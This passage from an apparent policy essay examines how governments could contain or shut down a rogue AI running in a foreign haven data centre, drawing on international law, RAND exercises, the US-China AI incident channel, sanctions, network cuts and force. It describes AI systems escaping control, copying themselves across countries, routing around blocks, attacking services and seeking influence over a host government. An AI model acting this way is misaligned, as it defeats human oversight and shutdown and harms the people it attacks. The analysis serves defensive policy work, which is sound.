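Sheltering an uncontrolled AI is risky for the host because nobody can guarantee that it will keep avoiding local targets. Unlike a Russian hacker, who usually has family in Russia and expects to grow old there, the AI has no ties to the country. The host government is also the only one that can switch off the machines, so the AI has more reason to seek influence over it than over other governments.

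China's leader, Xi Jinping, said at the White House in September 2026 that China and the United States should ensure that AI development stays "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). A government that believes this should want to know about a rogue AI on its territory, whoever the AI's current victims are.

The Russian government might still doubt the warning. Intelligence agencies dislike revealing how they learned something, so Russian officials might receive only an internet address and an alarming claim with little evidence. In 2021, Russian investigators complained that the Americans had withheld details about ransomware suspects.

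Moscow might also distrust an American warning that a Russian data centre threatened humanity, because the United States could say the same thing if it only wanted to close a successful Russian AI project. The warning would sound even less credible if the AI had escaped from an American company.

Or the host might value what the AI can do and believe it can manage the risk. Barnett similarly argues that developers have strong incentives to build a very capable model despite the danger, and he expects them to disagree about how risky it is to use. If an AI broke into American hospitals for a year without attacking a Russian one, Russian officials could easily conclude that the arrangement works.

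An attack on a Moscow hospital would probably change Russian officials' minds about sheltering a rogue AI faster than anything Washington could send them. The danger to the host is therefore a good reason to expect its help eventually, but that help may come too late.

### The duty to prevent harm from one's territory

The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. The ruling came in the Corfu Channel case, the leading case on what a state owes its neighbours. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because the Albanian authorities must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

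Because the duty depends on knowledge, a government that is unaware of the copies in Kazan breaks no rule. A foreign government can make it aware by sending good evidence. A host that knows but can't act probably breaks no rule either. In 2005, in a dispute between Congo and Uganda, the same court refused to treat Zaire's failure to act against rebels in a remote border region as toleration of them.

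Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them online. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the United Nations on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful cyber operations. Britain, which won the Corfu Channel case, said in 2021 that there was too little state practice to establish a binding rule of this kind for cyberspace.

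What the victim's government may do depends on whether the host has broken a legal duty. If it has, the victim may take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation. They must be proportionate and may not involve force. If the host has broken no duty, the victim can only plead necessity, which excuses a breach when nothing else would protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. A host that knows about the AI and does nothing therefore has the weakest legal protection.

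### Working out who is attacking

Washington would have to decide who was behind the attacks before it asked anyone for help. RAND, an American research organisation, ran four exercises on this problem over two months, starting in the spring of 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes them under the name "Robot Insurgency".

Each exercise lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 participants, who played the senior officials advising an American president. Of the 50 participants overall, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

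The players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks had hit other countries, and nobody knew who was responsible. After the players debated a response, the game jumped forward a week, and they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide, and had begun to take over factories.

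The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it.

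Some steps made sense no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

RAND's scenario hid the attacker's identity and then revealed it, which makes attribution look especially important. Every player represented the United States, so nobody had to decide how Beijing would react, and no government in the scenario refused to shut down machines on its soil. Attribution would be just as serious a problem if the AI ran in a haven, however. Attacks from Kazan would look like the work of Russian hackers or the Russian state, and Washington might retaliate against a government that did not know what was running there.

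### The US-China incident channel

Players in all four exercises wanted to have a back channel to China about rogue AI in place before a crisis. About a year and a half later, the two governments agreed to create something like it.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. China's State Council confirmed both the next day (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, ChinaTechNews, 2026). The American statement uses the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers, while the Chinese statement uses "AI". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz, 2026).

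The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that month that the announcement gave no date for opening the channel and did not define the incidents it would cover.

The US and China were still setting up the channel in mid-November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two sides had begun the work by establishing the dialogue. The channel was meant to let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also described the channel on 12 November as under development. It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November has taken place.

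A telephone line between the US and China would be easier to set up than the reporting system behind it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow.

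Such a channel would be most useful when the host does not know what is running on its territory. A willing government can have the power cut within hours of receiving a credible warning, and other states can legally ask it to. Nothing announced so far obliges either government to switch anything off, so the channel would do little if the host tolerates the AI or wants it.

The first warning might well go from Beijing to Washington, because the United States is the likely host state in cases like the following two. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from computers that an American company controlled. VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Russia is not part of the new arrangement, and its channel with Washington on ransomware closed after Russia invaded Ukraine.

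### Orders to operators based at home

If the host refuses to help, other states have to act without it. The times below are rough judgements and assume that somebody has already found the machines.

| Measure | What it needs | Time to take effect | Main legal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to the data centre's operator | An operator based in the state giving the order | Hours to days | Does the host's law forbid the operator to comply? |
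| Stopping chip exports | Control of the supply chain | Years | Few limits beyond trade treaties |
| Cutting cloud, network and payment services | Cooperation from private companies in several countries | Hours to weeks | Mostly the companies' contracts |
| Sanctions | The names of people or companies that help | Months or longer | Are they lawful without UN approval? |
| Remote disruption | A way into the host's systems | Minutes, after months of preparation | Does the intrusion violate sovereignty? |
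| Physical force | An exact location and readiness for war | Hours to days | Is it self-defence? |

The mildest of these measures relies on the rule that a state may regulate its own companies even when they act abroad. For example, American officials can order an American company to close an account at its data centre in Malaysia, and fine it at home if it refuses.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined how far this power might extend, using public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of total investment. Among projects described as serving AI, the American share of investment was 56 per cent.

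They combined this with an outside estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent brings the share that American law might reach to about 76 per cent.

That figure is rough. It uses spending as a measure of computing power, the data end in 2024, and projects worth 36 per cent of the investment had no known operator. Information on China was particularly scarce, so the figure may overstate the American share. Richardson and colleagues also expect that the United States would have to negotiate its claims with the host countries.

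The average is even less informative about havens, because American operators are common in Europe and the Americas, where most governments would probably help anyway. A data centre in Kazan would almost certainly have a Russian operator without an American head office that the United States could fine. China might be a greater threat to a rogue AI in some countries, because it could use the same power where the United States can't. In eight countries, Chinese companies were the only operators, foreign or domestic, with any identified investment, and the places where Chinese companies operate include Ghana and Zambia.

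### Cutting off chips, networks and payments

Richardson and colleagues found that every AI project whose chips they could identify used American designs. Export controls therefore reach most of the world, and a state is generally free to decide what it sells. But chips already in Kazan will run for years without new deliveries. Stopping exports would limit the AI's growth and make repairs harder, but would not help a hospital under attack today.

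Cutting off rented servers works much faster, provided the cloud company knows which customer to cut off. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance-work sites, which would make it harder for a rogue AI to rent machines, hold money or hire people. These checks would mainly keep the AI from spreading out of its haven, because the copies in Kazan could keep running without a foreign bank account if the Russian state supplied the building and the electricity.

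Other countries could also try to disconnect the haven from the internet. In March 2022 two large American carriers, Cogent and Lumen, stopped serving Russian customers, but Russia stayed online because other companies still carried its traffic. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, lets a member suspend international services if it notifies the others. The main obstacles are getting enough carriers in enough countries to take part, and the harm to millions of people who have nothing to do with the AI.

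Networks abroad could instead block traffic from the data centre's own addresses, which takes hours and harms few bystanders. But a capable AI would look for a way around the block, such as the kind of relay that OpenAI's models used against Hugging Face.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI from neutralising it, and warns that the danger returns if containment is lifted too early. Outsiders can contain an AI in a haven by isolating its data centre, but they cannot go in and erase the weights. They would have to maintain even a complete block until the host let somebody in or the machines wore out.

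### Zservers: a Russian host in Amsterdam

Some of the machines that companies in a haven rent out may be in another country. Zservers, also called XHost, was a Russia-based "bulletproof" hosting company, meaning that it rented servers to criminals and promised to keep their identities from the police. Dutch police say its customers included Conti and LockBit.

On 11 February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers and two Russians who allegedly ran it, SecurityWeek reports. Dutch police raided Zservers the next day and seized 127 servers on Paul van Vlissingenstraat in Amsterdam, according to the police statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Dutch Police shut down bulletproof hosting provider Zservers and seized 127 servers*. Reports give the same number and city, but SecurityWeek places the servers in a data centre, while NL Times' *Amsterdam police raid office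 tied to alleged Russian cybercrime outfit* (2025) describes the address as an office.

Russia's protection covered the company's owners but not its machines in Amsterdam. A Russian forum member had criticised the ransomware seller "Bugatti" for the same mistake four years earlier. Zservers probably accepted the risk for commercial reasons, since Dutch connections are fast and traffic from Amsterdam arouses less suspicion than traffic from Russia.

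The case doesn't show what share of Russia's criminal hosting is abroad. Turning the 127 servers into a percentage would require knowing how many Zservers had in Russia and elsewhere. Criminals also use other hosting companies in the Netherlands. In November 2025 Dutch police seized 250 servers from another bulletproof host, which had come up in more than 80 investigations (Paganini, 2025, *Dutch police takes down bulletproof hosting hub linked to 80+ cybercrime cases*). That company may have had no connection with Russia.

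A rogue AI might operate abroad for the same reasons as Zservers, and because Russia has few advanced chips. The Dutch police could reach any copies it ran in Amsterdam. But they had investigated Zservers for more than a year before the raid, and CyberInsider's *Police dismantle bulletproof hosting provider ZServers/XHost* describes the raid as the first time Dutch authorities had physically shut down a bulletproof host. In Palisade Research's experiment, an AI copied itself through three further countries in under three hours. To catch such an AI, the police would have to act much faster, unless a shortage of suitable chips kept it from moving.

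The sanctions came into force immediately but could only work slowly. They may deter a bank or a supplier of spare parts, but the AI itself has no reputation to protect and is unaffected by travel bans. Russia and China consider such sanctions unlawful without the approval of the UN Security Council, where both have a veto. Western governments reply that a state may choose whom it does business with.

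### Remote disruption and physical force

A foreign intelligence agency could break into the data centre's systems and disable the servers. The agency could disable them within minutes of getting in, but finding a way in may take months, and an AI that is good at hacking may also be good at spotting intruders. The attack would also warn any copy of the AI elsewhere that the agency had missed.

Governments disagree about whether such an operation is lawful. France said in 2019 that an unauthorised intrusion into its computer systems may violate its sovereignty. Britain's attorney general had argued in 2018 that no specific rule forbids intrusions that fall short of intervening in another state's affairs. Wiping a thousand servers in a Russian data centre would be hard to defend even under the British view, unless it counted as a countermeasure or an act of necessity.

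The Corfu Channel judgment counts against a state that wants to enter the host's territory and act in its place. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission. The court held Albania responsible for the explosions, but it also held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by removing the mines.

Gruetzemacher's framework mostly leaves geopolitics aside, but he writes that stopping an AI that has become entrenched worldwide will require either coordination or violations of other nations' sovereignty. He sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 responses disrupt at most a single data centre. Class 1 includes closing groups of data centres and breaking up networks, and Class 2 means shutting down critical infrastructure such as the power supply, which would do catastrophic harm to the public. If a thousand copies of a rogue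 AI were running in one building in Ohio, a Class 0 response would be enough, and the operator could switch them off. If the building were in Kazan, the engineering would be no harder, but another state would need Russia's consent or would have to breach its sovereignty.

Barnett is more hopeful about uncooperative governments. He writes that a small number of them "might be manageable through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force". But he is referring to states that refuse to let others track their AI chips, and he warns that enough untracked hardware in such states could defeat the effort. He is mainly concerned with the training of new models. Running an existing rogue AI takes far fewer chips, so a state with too few to matter for training could still shelter one.

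Much also depends on which state refuses to cooperate. Barnett imagines an agreement led by the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. Together they could put great pressure on a small country. A threat to bomb a data centre in Russia would be much less believable, because Russia has nuclear weapons. If China were the host, the agreement would have lost one of its two leaders.

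The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. The United States claimed self-defence when it struck Islamic State in Syria in 2014, arguing that the Syrian government was unable or unwilling to deal with the group itself. Many governments have never accepted that argument. No court has decided whether a cyberattack by a program that no state directs could be an armed attack. A cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles would make the case for self-defence much stronger.

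Military force can disable data centres, as the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres showed. Barnett and colleagues think shutting down an AI that runs only in data centres would be technically fairly straightforward, but say that finding the machines could be very difficult. If the AI has also spread to personal computers, they are unsure whether anyone could shut it down.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three last resorts that one state could in principle use quickly and alone in that situation. It could set off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, typically by exploding a nuclear weapon far above the ground to damage electronics below. It could also try to shut down the global internet, or release specialised AI against the rogue one. According to Gruetzemacher, this specialised AI includes programs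 that hunt down rogue copies. It also includes "digital vermin", which would multiply quickly and use up the computing resources the rogue AI needs.

Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) summarises Vermeer's findings that none of the three is reliable and all could do enormous collateral damage. Players in RAND's exercises had considered a similar range of attacks, from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but did not know which would work. Barnett adds that some data centres are shielded against such a pulse.

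These weapons are meant for an AI that has spread everywhere, which would no longer need a haven. Against a single host, the damage would be far out of proportion. An electromagnetic pulse over Kazan could disable hospitals hundreds of kilometres away, and it would not stop a copy already running in Ohio.
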